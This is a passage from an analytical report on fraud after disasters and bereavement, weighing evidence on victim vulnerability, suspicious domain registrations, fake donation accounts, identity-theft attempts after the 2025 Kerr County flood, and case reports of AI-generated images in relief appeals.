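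The adjusted result is easy to misread because controlling for a factor such as loneliness means comparing a widow with an equally lonely woman whose husband is alive. If bereavement raises the risk by making people lonely, that comparison would remove the effect. The unadjusted figure, 0.016, is therefore more useful for predicting who will fall for a scam, but the researchers judged it too small to matter in practice.

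The Rush study is better evidence than the AARP survey on whether misfortune makes people easier to defraud, because the misfortunes it recorded came before the fraud. It makes a large and lasting effect on older people unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the first weeks after a funeral.

- The researchers counted negative events together, so a husband's death was one event among others.
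- They asked once a year. If widows were easy to deceive for two months and then recovered, an annual interview would mostly miss it.
- The questionnaire is about general habits with strangers. A caller who knows the name of the dead man and of the funeral home is a different test, and a person who never listens to telemarketers might well listen to him.

The sample is also small for this purpose. Suppose that 3% of the 1,272 participants, or 38 people, lost a spouse in a given year. An average of 8.8% of participants reported fraud each year, so about three of the 38 would report it even if widowhood had no effect. If widowhood doubled the risk, about seven would. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the researchers would have had to analyse widowhood separately over many years to detect it.

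There is some evidence of a short-lived effect. *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults*, from the Keck School of Medicine of USC, describes a study that surveyed the same people repeatedly at short intervals. When participants were having more trouble than usual in their relationships, they tended to report greater vulnerability to financial exploitation two weeks later. Lim, one of the researchers, advises families to watch for events such as the death of a close friend. That is a reasonable extension of the finding, but the study measured dissatisfaction with relationships and self-reported vulnerability, not bereavement or money lost.

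Recent surveys haven't filled the gap. The closest, by the research company OXIL, gave a separate figure for people who had recently lost someone. According to SecurityBrief UK, that figure was slightly lower than those for parents of pre-school children and people who called themselves impulsive. Respondents who thought their circumstances had made scams harder to spot most often blamed tiredness. If grief makes people vulnerable mainly by leaving them exhausted and distracted, the recently bereaved may be in much the same position as parents of young children. But the survey relies on people's own explanations and can't show whether the death came before the scam.

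A proper test would follow couples from before the death and compare monthly fraud rates among the newly widowed with those among married people of the same age. The US Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans conducted every two years since 1992, already has part of the necessary data because victims are asked what year the fraud happened. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used this survey, or any other source, to isolate the effect of a spouse's death on fraud.

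### Loneliness, widowhood and age

Loneliness has the most consistent evidence behind it. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, studied people known to have answered a scam. US postal inspectors intercept envelopes that victims send to fraudulent mail schemes, and return the money. The researchers wrote to the return addresses, with a $2 bill visible through the envelope window, and 23% replied. They analysed answers from 823 people aged 60 or over, with an average age of nearly 78.

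Respondents reported an average of 7.6 payments to scams in the past year. Each step up on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more payments. Playing the lottery, entering sweepstakes, answering calls from unknown numbers and staying on the line with telemarketers were also associated with more payments. People who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more payments than those who thought they could. The study has no comparison group of people who never responded to a scam, so it helps explain why some victims pay repeatedly, but not why they first paid.

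More than a third of the respondents reported no fraud in the past year, although inspectors had intercepted money sent from their address. In some households, a different person may have filled in the form. Other respondents had probably forgotten, felt ashamed, or still believed in the prize. Every survey that asks people whether they have been victims, including the Rush study, presumably misses some for the same reasons. If bereaved people are more likely than others to keep quiet about a fraud, such surveys would underestimate their risk.

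Other studies also link loneliness to fraud. In the Rush data, lonelier participants had higher susceptibility scores. *Loneliest Seniors Vulnerable to Fraud*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, cited a 2013 study in which fraud was three times as common among extremely depressed or lonely people over 50 as among others. It also described a British scam in which criminals got money from lonely older men by posing as widows of men killed in the 9/11 attacks.

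Social contact seems to protect people less than one would expect. In the 2024 study by DeLiema and colleagues, living with others, seeing friends and family often, and asking trusted people for financial advice made no clear difference. Sur and colleagues found that participants with more social support reported more fraud, perhaps because a relative who looks at the bank statement makes fraud harder to overlook. Scammers also tell victims to keep the matter secret, and friends sometimes pass on bad investments themselves. In the 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues, however, people with nobody to discuss the offer with lost money more often. These findings are compatible if protection depends on whether a person talks about the particular offer before paying, rather than on how many friends they have.

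The evidence on widowhood is weaker, and much of it mixes widowed people with others. In the 2019 survey, those who lost money were more often widowed or divorced. Among the known mail-fraud victims, 34% were widowed, but many people of 78 are. Married and unmarried victims in that group reported the same number of payments, but "unmarried" included divorced and never-married people. The analysis also controlled for loneliness, which would hide any effect that widowhood has by making people lonely. In the Rush study, Sur and colleagues simulated what would happen if everybody had high well-being and little loneliness. Susceptibility fell by about 17% on average, and by more among widowed, divorced or single people. This suggests that some widowed people have more to gain from help, but not that their spouse's death put them at risk.

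The criminologist Mark Button is more definite in *How vulnerable are you to scams?* (2025), a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?. He said that people who have recently lost a partner are at a very vulnerable stage because they no longer have anyone to talk things over with. He may well be right, but this is a judgement from experience, not a measurement.

There is better evidence that scammers look for widows. The 2024 study by DeLiema and colleagues cites an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to keep scammers talking online and found that they preferred an invented older widow to younger characters. A romance fraudster also told AARP that the dating sites he used were full of people who had recently lost a spouse. Both suggest that widows are more exposed to fraud because scammers seek them out, which would produce more widowed victims even if widows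 are no easier to fool than anyone else.

The evidence that older people are more likely to be victims of fraud is mixed. Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older people were more often victims of online fraud. In England and Wales, middle-aged people have had the highest rates of victimization, according to Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Extended editorial*, though the rates for people over 65 are rising. In South Korea, the share of frauds with a victim aged 60 or over rose from about 7.5% in 2018 to 14.2% in 2022. A Japanese paper, *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, cites a US study of 4,661 people over 50 in which younger participants were more likely to be victims.

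Whether older or younger people are better at spotting a scam probably depends on how the scammer makes contact. When the British regulator Ofcom showed people a mock scam email, those over 65 spotted it more often than those aged 25 to 34, as Which? reported. People aged 16 to 24 were better than the over-65s at spotting a fake social media profile.

Older fraud victims lose more on average. In 2022 the average loss reported to Action Fraud, the British reporting centre, was £2,052 for victims aged 18 to 24 and £13,112 for those aged 75 or over, according to figures that Button and colleagues obtained. But average wealth in the UK was about £15,100 at ages 16 to 24 and £271,800 at 75 or over, so the larger losses don't show that older victims are more gullible.

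The baseline rate of reported fraud among older Americans has also been rising. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which has asked participants whether they were victims of fraud in the past five years. The share who said yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. Nearly all of those frauds would have happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a forecaster who found a similar increase over the following decade couldn't simply attribute it to AI.

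### Profiles of survivors, donors and the bereaved

The profiles below rate each trait by the evidence behind it. A trait is well supported if the evidence is consistent, even if that evidence comes from studies of fraud in general. It is contested if good studies disagree, and assumed if experts assert it but nobody has measured it properly.

| Target group | Trait | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
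| Survivors | Most displaced people meet a possible scam within a month | Well supported | Census figures used by GAO; the exact share is uncertain |
| Survivors | They meet more scams than people elsewhere | Assumed | No survey has a comparison group |
| Survivors | Shock and urgency make them more likely to comply | Assumed | Surveys counted encounters, not compliance |
| Survivors | Those with little spare money pay more often | Well supported | Older mail-fraud victims; not tested after a disaster |
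| Donors | They give in haste, out of compassion | Assumed | Opinion of accountants in the Journal of Accountancy |
| Donors | Some also pay other kinds of scam | Well supported | Older mail-fraud victims only |
| The bereaved | Lonely people are at higher risk | Well supported | Several studies of older people |
| The bereaved | Widowed people are at higher risk | Contested | Link in 2019 survey, none among mail-fraud victims |
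| The bereaved | Recent grief lowers resistance to scams | Contested | AARP against Sur and colleagues |
| The bereaved | Scammers seek them out | Assumed | One experiment and offenders' accounts, no rates |
| All three | Older people are more often victims | Contested | Results vary by country and type of scam |
| All three | Older victims lose more money | Well supported | Loss reports for fraud in general |

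The donor profile is the least detailed, because researchers have hardly studied donors as a separate group. The best evidence comes from the mail-fraud victims, 21% of whom reported paying a charity scam in the past year. Nearly half of the whole sample had fallen for at least two of the five types of scam in the questionnaire. In *Who's at Risk and Why?*, Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025) found that among 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 or over, earlier experience of fraud was associated with more exposure and larger losses. So some donors to a fake hurricane fund will be people who also send money to fake lotteries. These repeat victims are probably a minority of those who give $50 through a link on social media, and no survey has described the rest.

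Even a well-supported trait may not identify individual victims. Leguizamon and colleagues tested a six-question scale of financial worry and vulnerability that 304 people had completed in 2018. By 2022, 19 of them had reported a fraud that happened since. Of the third with the highest scores, 12.5% reported fraud, compared with 1.9% of the third with the lowest. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict fraud.

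These rates are rough because they are based on only 19 victims. If a bank had used the scale to decide whom to warn, it would have contacted 96 people and reached 12 of the 19 future victims, a precision of about 13%. The other 84 would have received an unnecessary letter, which does little harm. If the bank had delayed those customers' payments instead, it would have inconvenienced seven people for every one it protected.

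## Measurements of websites, accounts and identity theft attempts

Researchers can often find out within a day when a web address was created. They can also count the social media accounts that ask for donations and the applications that thieves file in survivors' names. Unlike surveys, these measurements don't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. They also don't require a victim to notice or report anything, so they are the fastest evidence available after a disaster. But they measure attempts, and someone still has to decide which of those are fraudulent.

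### How researchers watch new domains

People buy web addresses from companies called registrars. Other organizations, called registries, run the endings, such as .com and .org, and keep a master list of the names in use under each one, called a zone file. Researchers can get daily copies of many zone files, compare each copy with the previous day's to find new names, and search those for "relief", "quake" or the name of a storm.

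It is often hard to find out when a domain name was registered. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, traced 690,502 domains that criminals had used for phishing. The official lookup services, WHOIS and its successor RDAP, gave registration dates for only 62.4% of them. The researchers raised that to 76.3% by also using zone files, logs of the security certificates that websites obtain, and records of when a name first appeared in internet traffic.

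Country endings are a larger gap. They account for over a third of all domains, and their registries often publish little or no registration data, according to the consultancy Interisle's *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026). A count could easily miss a fake appeal under Venezuela's ending, .ve. Scammers can also avoid registering a new domain by using a free page builder or breaking into someone else's website. About a third of the phishing domains that Lim and colleagues studied were legitimate sites that criminals had hijacked.

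*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared phishing domain registrations across registrars and domain endings. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and free extras such as web hosting with 88% more. Registrars that let software open accounts or buy names automatically had 401% more. These are correlations, but they suggest that a disaster-themed domain deserves more suspicion if it was cheap and came from a registrar that caters to bulk buyers.

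### Earthquakes, fires and named storms

On 24 June 2026, earthquakes struck north-central Venezuela. Cluley (2026) reported in *Scammers race to cash in on Venezuelan earthquake disaster* that the threat intelligence firm WhoisXML API found 212 new domains referring to the disaster within five days, and none in the three days before it. Registrations began on the day of the disaster, peaked at 105 on 25 June, and tapered off over the next three days. Of the 212 names, 110 mentioned aid or donations, 56 mentioned earthquakes, 52 mentioned rescue or "SOS", and 12 mentioned missing or affected people.

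ABTdomain's *This week in domain intelligence* (2026) gives a different count for the same event. It includes only .com names that consist entirely of letters and contain "venezuela", whether or not they refer to the earthquake. Registrations of these names rose from 21 in the week before the disaster to 282 in the week of the disaster. Both figures are correct, but a forecast of "at least 250 domains" would have come true by this count and not by the other, so it would need to specify the search terms and domain endings.

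The same table shows that keyword counts can mislead. Registrations containing "alive", a word that might well be on a watch list for missing-person scams, almost tripled that week, from 66 to 188, because a single operator was buying names for beauty products. Names containing "challenger" rose by a larger percentage than those containing "venezuela", also because of one bulk buyer.

WhoisXML API also found that 93% of the 212 domains showed no individual contact for the owner. This is weak evidence of fraud without the figure for honest sites, because ordinary buyers use privacy services too, and European data protection law can keep an owner's details out of public records. SC Media's *New websites referencing Venezuela earthquake pose online risks* (2026) added that the domains were registered through 28 registrars, that the researchers had identified no single operator, and that many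 might belong to legitimate organisations. Some of the new sites were already asking for Bitcoin without any proof that it would reach victims, which is a better reason for suspicion.

The numbers were smaller after the Texas floods of July 2025. BforeAI sells protection against malicious domains, and its *Advisory* (2025) reported over 70 suspicious or malicious domains within ten days. Only 13 were registered in the week when the floods made the news, while 46 were older domains whose records had changed since January. A search limited to new registrations would therefore have missed most of the domains the company considered suspicious. Some of the older domains may have been unrelated to the floods, since owners also update records for ordinary reasons.

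The counts don't show that Venezuela attracted three times as many scammers as Texas, because the Venezuelan figure includes every matching name, legitimate or not, while BforeAI counted only names its analysts found suspicious. Their examples include a name combining "texas", "flood" and "attorney", which a real law firm might have bought, and a shop selling "Pray for Texas" shirts with no visible link to any relief effort. The shop is a scam only if it deceives buyers about where their money goes. The advisory also gives the number of suspicious registrations as 45 in one place, without explaining why this differs from the 70.

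BforeAI's *Threat Research Report* analysed 119 domains related to the Los Angeles fires that were registered between 8 and 13 January 2025. For *Predicting Cyber Fraud Through Real-World Events*, Stemler and Fetterman searched 213 million domains registered between 2023 and mid-2025 and found an average of 313 disaster-themed names a day. January 2025 had the most such names of any month, and the surge began within hours of the first evacuation alerts for the fires. Words such as "firestorm" and "supplies", which had hardly appeared in December, became common. Some of the names promoted cryptocurrency. DomainTools' *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* described one site that presented a fire-themed coin as a donation fund.

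Stemler and Fetterman found that bursts of domain registrations after disasters were short, while cryptocurrency-related registrations stayed high for months after prices rose. Domain counts are therefore mostly useful in the first days after a disaster, and would do little to predict the contractor scams that follow repair work a year later.

Unlike earthquakes, hurricanes have names that are published in advance. Axios' *These names could be remembered for all the wrong reasons* (2025) listed the season's 21 names on 30 May 2025, including Melissa. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica about five months later, and Netcraft's *Hurricane Melissa Jamaica Relief Scams* describes the phishing and fake charity drives that followed. The lists repeat every six years, except that the names of especially deadly or costly storms are retired. Some people therefore buy domain names for storms years ahead. FairWinds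 Partners' *Storm Prep* noted that a company called Weather Risk Solutions already owned the .com name for Hurricane Sandy.

NPR's *As Irma Approaches Florida, Stay Ahead Of Hurricane Scams* (2017) reported that the Center for Internet Security counted more than 500 domains associated with Hurricane Harvey as the storm approached Texas. CircleID's *Lessons Learned from Harvey and Irma* (2017) reported thousands of domains associated with the two hurricanes between 28 August and 8 September. It also described buyers who register domains a year or more ahead, combining every name on the list of storm names with words such as "attorney" or "claims".

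These early registrations could give a forecaster lead time, which an earthquake never does. But the earlier a domain is registered, the less it reveals about fraud, because speculators are buying too. Ullrich (2006), in *Ernesto domain name registrations up*, found 18 new domains about Hurricane Ernesto in one day, 17 of them bought by the same person. They combined the storm's name with words such as "insurance", "money", "video" and "weather", under both .com and .net. That looks like someone hoping to resell them or earn money from advertising. The jump from nothing to 105 in a day after an earthquake is at least easy to see, but before a hurricane an analyst has to separate any scammers from the many speculators and lawyers who registered domains first.

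### What became of the pandemic domains

*A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names* (Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of what people do with crisis domains. It covers 166,825 domains containing "covid" or "corona" that people registered between late December 2019 and September 2020. Registrations peaked around March 2020, about a month before the first worldwide peak in new infections.

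Registrations gave a month's warning of infections rather than scams. The researchers did not date the fraudulent sites, so their data can't show whether registrations rose before fraud did. Buyers were probably reacting to the news. Infections were still climbing in October, long after registrations had settled at a steady rate, so the relationship held only for the first wave.

Fewer than half of the domains, 77,333, led to a working website. The researchers drew a random sample of 10,000 of these sites and sorted them by their responses and screenshots.

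| What the site showed | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some content | 4,188 | 41.9% |
| A placeholder for a name not in use ("parked") | 2,138 | 21.4% |
| An error message | 1,663 | 16.6% |
| The default page of newly installed software | 1,402 | 14.0% |
| Nothing | 609 | 6.1% |

Three people classified 1,000 of the sites with content by hand. They judged about 70% to be useful: 405 gave health information, 123 offered tools such as maps, 109 sold related products, 72 supported volunteering, fundraising and similar activities, and two dealt with social security. This suggests that about 30% of all working websites in the sample were useful. Most of the others were still empty, and their owners could later use them for any purpose.

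The sites labelled "useful" could also include scams, because the assessors worked mainly from screenshots. They would have classed a convincing shop that took money for masks and never sent them under sales, and a fake hospital appeal under activities. All three assessors agreed on only 477 of the 1,000 sites. The 70% is therefore better evidence that crisis domains serve many purposes than that most of them are safe.

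To estimate how many of the pandemic websites were malicious, the researchers used VirusTotal, a service that checks an address against dozens of security scanners. At least one scanner flagged 6,362 of the 10,000 sites, or 64%. But a single scanner flagged 6,256 of those, possibly because the words "covid" and "corona" in the address triggered it. When the researchers counted only sites that at least two scanners flagged, the number fell to 357, or 3.6%.

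### From new domains to scams

Estimating the number of scams from a count of new domains requires knowing what share are used for scams, and nobody has measured that share for the Venezuelan names. Figures for domains in general give a plausible range. Rose and Aaron found that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of the domains created in 2025 under generic endings (those not tied to a country). Browsers and email providers use these blocklists to identify dangerous addresses. Rose and Aaron projected that criminals had actually bought close to 20% of the domains. Under .com, the blocklisted share was 4.9%.

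Suppose an analyst checks the 212 Venezuelan domains with a detector that catches 90% of bad sites and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The table shows the average results to expect if 20% of the domains are bad and if 5% are.

| Share of sites that are bad | Bad sites | Bad sites flagged | Good sites flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.4 | 38.2 | 17.0 | 69% |
| 5% | 10.6 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 32% |

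Whether 32% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A charity regulator with one employee could check the 30 flagged sites by hand in an afternoon and find nearly all the fraudulent ones. An internet provider that automatically blocked all 30 would cut off two honest sites for each fraudulent one, and the honest sites might include a volunteers' list of missing people.

Stemler and Fetterman came closest to measuring whether a disaster theme makes a domain more suspicious. They flagged 24.26% of disaster-themed domains as fraudulent, compared with 23.10% of all new domains, so the theme made little difference. They used a rough measure, treating a domain as fraudulent if its server address had a history of malware or similar abuse. They expected this to inflate the rates, because many websites can share one server address. The method would also miss a fake charity on a server with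 a clean record.

Blocklists are more reliable, but they can be slow. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection for domains that criminals had bought for phishing. At that rate, a domain registered at the Venezuelan peak on 25 June would have reached a blocklist around 11 July. After detection, phishing domains stayed reachable for another 11.5 days on average. *Attacks by Content* (2025), a paper on how false web content misleads AI systems, notes that donations to disaster charities are typically greatest immediately after the event. Much of the money could therefore be gone before a blocklist includes the domain.

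Detection is much faster when scammers imitate a company. Sites copying the US Postal Service or the Russian retailer Ozon reached the blocklists in under two days. Kawaoka and colleagues suggested that crisis names might be harder to police because nobody owns "covid", while a trademark owner can object to lookalike names. Nobody owns "earthquake" either. In Texas, fewer than 10% of the names that BforeAI considered suspicious were on VirusTotal or the major blocklists.

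An alternative is to judge a domain by its registration record alone, which is available immediately. Munny, Alam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains*, using 67,907 domains that Oklahoma officials had confirmed as part of a wave of fake road-toll demands. Their model used each domain's registrar, top-level domain, name server and registration date, and reached 80.4% accuracy and 92.3% sensitivity.

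Every domain in the data was already a confirmed scam, and the model predicted which ones would be suspended. It never had to distinguish a fake toll site from a real one, so 92.3% is not an estimate of the share of fake charities that a similar model would catch.

The toll scammers registered domains in bursts and bought 72.9% of them through one provider, while the 212 Venezuelan domains came through 28 registrars. One large operation would probably have concentrated its purchases more, so the Venezuelan pattern fits many separate buyers better, though it doesn't show how many of them were honest.

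### Fake donation accounts on social media

Scammers on social media don't need a website. *Pirates of Charity* (Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of fake donation appeals on social media. Between March and May 2024, the researchers searched X, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Telegram for 78 phrases that combined words such as "donate" with causes such as cancer, earthquakes or Ukraine, then narrowed the results in two steps.

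| Step | Accounts remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results, with about 3.05 million posts | 151,966 |
| Accounts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged to be posting about donations | 37,347 |
| Accounts with a link, email address or phone number that security services rated as dangerous | 832 |

The researchers kept a link only if at least two VirusTotal scanners flagged it, because a manual check had shown that single flags were often wrong. That left 252 of 118,735 links. They checked email addresses and phone numbers with a commercial fraud-scoring service and kept only those that scored above 85%. The three groups consist of 369, 257 and 201 accounts, which add up to 827 even before removing duplicates. The published total is 832, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

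The 832 accounts are 0.5% of the original accounts and 2.2% of those that posted about donations. The second figure is the more useful base rate. Disaster relief was the third-largest theme, with 87 accounts and 426 posts, behind urgent, time-limited appeals and animal rescue. The researchers did not time their search to follow a particular disaster, so the 87 accounts are closer to an everyday level than to a surge.

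Account age was a poor indicator of fraud. The typical scam account dated from 2018, and on X from 2011, so the researchers suspected that scammers were using old accounts taken from other people. A filter that looked only for new accounts, as one might for new domains, would have missed many of them.

Acharya and colleagues then asked two outside organisations to check their results. They sent PayPal 1,898 email addresses connected with the scam accounts, and PayPal matched 1,513 to its customers. It had restricted 26% of those customers at some point, mainly because of identity checks, compliance concerns or risky activity such as unauthorised access. This supports the researchers' suspicions, but they didn't report how often PayPal restricts ordinary customers who collect donations, and the reasons for the restrictions didn't specifically include charity fraud.

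The check on cryptocurrency was weaker. The researchers sent 142 payment addresses to Chainabuse, a database of reported cryptocurrency scams. Of these, 31 were invalid, and Chainabuse flagged only 4 of the other 111 as suspicious. The addresses had received about $247 million, but one of them accounted for $241 million. Without the two largest, the total was about $3.1 million across 94 addresses. The researchers said they couldn't confirm that all the transactions were related to scams.

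The researchers acknowledged that their filters were conservative. When they checked 250 posts that GPT-4o had accepted as donation-related, they agreed with every decision. Of 250 posts it had rejected, 33 were in languages other than English and 19 had too little text to judge, such as only hashtags and contact details. After an earthquake in Venezuela, a filter with that weakness could miss many appeals in Spanish.

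The commercial risk service gave high scores to 42 of 50 phone numbers and email addresses from a public list of known scammers, missing about one in six. It scored all 50 harmless contacts at zero, but those belonged to the researchers' friends and relatives. A small relief group that has just emailed thousands of strangers would be harder to identify as harmless.

A more basic limitation of all the security services in the last step is that they rely on records of past abuse. A scammer who opens a new email account on the day of a flood, asks for donations to a new payment address and includes no link would pass every filter. The 832 therefore probably underrepresent scams from the first days after a disaster. However, the last step doesn't depend on how the appeals are worded, so software that writes flawless English would not have helped these scammers avoid detection if they had kept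 using a known bad phone number.

### Fundraisers and reused payment details

Fundraising platforms can examine a campaign before anyone donates to it. *I call BS* (2020) collected over 700 online campaigns for medical costs, emergencies and memorials, labelled each as fraudulent or not, and trained software to tell the two apart using the text and images available when each campaign was created. Early screening matters for disaster appeals because most of the money may arrive within days.

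The low base rate is again the difficulty. The same paper cites an estimate from GoFundMe, one of the largest platforms, that fewer than 0.1% of campaigns are fraudulent. At exactly 0.1%, there would be 100 frauds among 100,000 campaigns. The detector from the Venezuelan example would flag 90 of them along with 9,990 honest campaigns, so its precision would be less than 1%. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of honest campaigns, about 11 of every 12 campaigns it flagged would be honest. GoFundMe has an interest in a low number and can't count undiscovered frauds, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to change the result much. The rate may be higher after a disaster, and a platform could reasonably be less tolerant of suspicious campaigns for a few weeks.

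*Attacks by Content* cites FTC advice that the two most effective ways to check an appeal are to find out who is behind the campaign and to search for earlier uses of its photographs. In the first hours after a death or disaster, the organiser is hard to check because there may be nothing reliable online about even a real new charity. The paper suggests that AI agents that donate on a user's behalf may be especially vulnerable for this reason. Image searches work when a scammer has copied a picture from an old flood, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find.

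Payment and contact details are harder to invent than names and photographs, because scammers need working ones to collect money. Of the 832 accounts that Acharya and colleagues identified, 355 shared a link, email address or phone number with at least one other. These formed 74 groups, the largest with 42 accounts. An investigator who has confirmed one fake appeal can use its payment link to find others with unrelated names and photographs. The scammers also used established fundraising services. In late September 2024, 37 active fundraisers linked to the accounts had collected over $252,620 from 3,696 people, an average of about $68 each.

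Reuse of payment details is not proof of fraud, since branches of a real charity may all share one donation page. It is most useful for finding other appeals linked to a known case. It is less useful against scammers who can open a new account for each appeal, and how easily they can do that depends more on a bank's identity checks than on AI writing tools.

### Identity theft attempts in Kerr County

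Reused details also appear in the best-known measurement of identity theft after a disaster. On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, home to about 54,000 people. *Exploiting Disaster* (Cook, 2025) examined applications for bank accounts, payment services and government aid that gave addresses in the county's postcodes. The share of residents facing identity theft attempts rose from 0.4% before the flood to 1.5% after it.

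Cook works for Socure, a company that sells fraud detection, and Socure used its own models to determine which applications counted as attempts. The finding could still be right, and a company that screens applications for many banks and agencies can see things that no single police force can. But Socure benefits if customers believe that disasters bring a surge in fraud, and the report includes no comparison with a similar county that didn't flood and no outside check.

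The report's figures are also inconsistent. Besides 0.4%, it gives the county's usual identity theft rate as 7.4%, and puts identity fraud in the month before the flood at between 1% and 3%. These may be shares of different totals, but Cook doesn't specify the totals. They matter because a rate can rise even if the number of attacks doesn't. If 40 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, the rate is 0.4%. If flooded households then stop applying for credit cards and the number of applications halves, the same 40 attempts make the rate 0.8%.

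Several attempts can also target the same person. The report lists 20 applications made between 8 and 15 August with the same Kerrville resident's Social Security number and date of birth, seven of them on the first day, almost all with different email addresses. A few dozen residents targeted this often could account for hundreds of attempts. Elsewhere in the data, one phone number appeared on 987 applications in 25 states.

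The timing is more useful for forecasting than the size of the rise. Attempts increased within 48 hours of the flood, before any federal aid was available. Cook interprets this as thieves opening accounts to receive the money later. Attempts doubled once the government announced relief, returned to normal in late August and more than doubled again in mid-September, around the time officials extended the programmes. With half a dozen announcements and deadlines in eleven weeks, some would fall near a spike by chance. The report also dates the first relief announcement to 7 July in one passage and 9 July in another. It is still plausible that announcements caused the spikes, because thieves can only claim relief money once a programme exists, and 28.8% of the attempts after the flood were aimed at government disaster relief. An agency usually knows when it will announce an extension, so it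 could tell banks beforehand.

Cook also reports that attackers strike within hours of predictable disasters such as hurricanes, but after a short lag when the disaster is sudden. The Kerr County figures cover only one flood, so they can't establish this pattern.

Press coverage such as FinTech Global's *Socure report reveals fraud surge after Texas flood disaster aid* (2025) emphasised organised domestic and international rings. By Socure's figures, about 6% of the fraud came from abroad, and at least 30% of that, or roughly 2% of the total, came from one Chinese group. The group had been building up false and stolen identities for over two years. Most Kerr County residents whose data it used had probably never heard from it, so these were frauds rather than scams, and advice about suspicious callers would not have prevented them. Cook writes that such groups increasingly use AI, but does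 not count the applications that involved it.

None of the stolen identities belonged to people who had died or gone missing in the flood, but 135 deaths are too few to tell whether this contradicts the warnings about thieves who use the names of the dead. If thieves had picked 800 of the county's residents at random, their picks would have included about two of the dead on average, and none of them about one time in seven.

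## Case reports of AI-made material used after disasters

Counts of new domains and suspicious applications can show that scammers were active, but rarely whether they used AI. Reporters, fact-checkers and investigators can sometimes tell, because they examine one appeal at a time. Many of the AI images they have found since 2023 were unrelated to fraud. People made pictures of collapsed buildings and rescued children to win followers, to score political points or, in one case, as a tribute. A convincing case of AI-assisted fraud therefore needs evidence that AI produced the material and that someone used it to deceive people out of money or data, and few reports have both.

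### Türkiye and Syria, February 2023

The earthquakes struck Türkiye on 6 February 2023. Two days later Panagiotis Kotridis, a retired major general in the Greek fire service, posted a picture on Facebook of a Greek firefighter holding a small child among ruins. He had made it with Photoshop and Midjourney, an AI image generator, to honour the Greek rescuers working there. On 10 February someone opened a Twitter account that used the picture to ask for cryptocurrency, according to Loka (2023) of the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts.

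The picture is certainly AI-made, since Kotridis said so. Others had already suspected it. Twitter users noticed that the firefighter had six digits on his right hand, and Loka found that the unit badge on his sleeve was blurred. For the BBC article *Scammers profit from Turkey-Syria earthquake*, the broadcaster's research department asked Midjourney for a firefighter rescuing a child after an earthquake and got similar pictures.

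The appeal was very probably a scam. The account posted it eight times in 12 hours. One of its two cryptocurrency addresses had appeared in scam and spam tweets in 2018, and the other had appeared beside pornography on VK, a Russian social network. The person behind the account denied any fraud to the BBC and offered receipts as proof, but had sent none when the story was published.

It is unknown whether anyone paid. *2023 Turkey–Syria earthquake victims*, part of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, states that scammers "tricked people into sending funds". The BBC described the request but reported no payments. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of what each address receives, so someone could have checked for payments, although the record for an address in use since 2018 would also include money from earlier schemes.

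Madonna posted the same picture in a genuine appeal, urging her fans to give to Ahbap, a Turkish charity, as Proto Thema's *Madonna posts emotional Greek EMAK with Turkish child photo* (2023) reported. Software that detects AI images would have flagged both her post and the scam. The two appeals differed in where the money went, so the payment details were better evidence of fraud than the picture.

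The BBC did find donations to another fundraiser, but it reported no use of AI there. The account @TurkeyRelief, which had joined Twitter in January, before the earthquakes, was collecting money through PayPal. It had received $900, but $500 of that came from its own creator, apparently to make the fundraiser look active, so other people had given at most $400 before PayPal suspended the account. On TikTok, scammers showed a photograph of a distressed child that had been on Twitter since 2018 and asked viewers for digital gifts, which creators can turn into money.

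### Hurricane Helene, September 2024

Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida on 26 September 2024. The best-known AI picture of the storm showed a crying girl in a life jacket, holding a puppy in a boat on floodwater. Some people who shared it said it came from North Carolina. The British fact-checkers Full Fact concluded in *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* that it appeared to be AI-made, partly after looking at uncropped versions. Their conclusion is probably right, though the evidence is weaker than a confession from the person who made the picture.

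Much of the sharing was political. Harrison Dupré reported in *Screaming Into the Boomer Void* that right-wing influencers and close allies of Donald Trump had repeatedly posted the picture. Fact-checks could do little to change the minds of some people who, according to 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop*, knew it was AI-generated and did not care that the scene had never happened.

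Other people were after advertising income. Boing Boing's *Please stop sharing AI generated Hurricane Helene images* (2024), published eleven days after landfall, cited earlier reporting that most such content is made to exploit Facebook's algorithm for engagement and revenue. It also quoted someone who suspected that one source of fake storm pictures wanted to sell AI-generated prints. A buyer who receives the print has not been scammed, unless the seller claimed that the money would go to survivors.

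The claim that scammers used the girl's picture comes from warnings. Georgia Highlands College told students in *Hurricane Relief Fraud* (2024) that the picture was bait for a link to a false relief effort or for stealing personal information, but it did not show such a link. The Louisville television station WDRB reported that AI photographs were circulating as accounts asked for donations, but it named no account and no loss. A resident it interviewed was "sure there are a million stories out there" of people falling for such scams, but the report did not include any.

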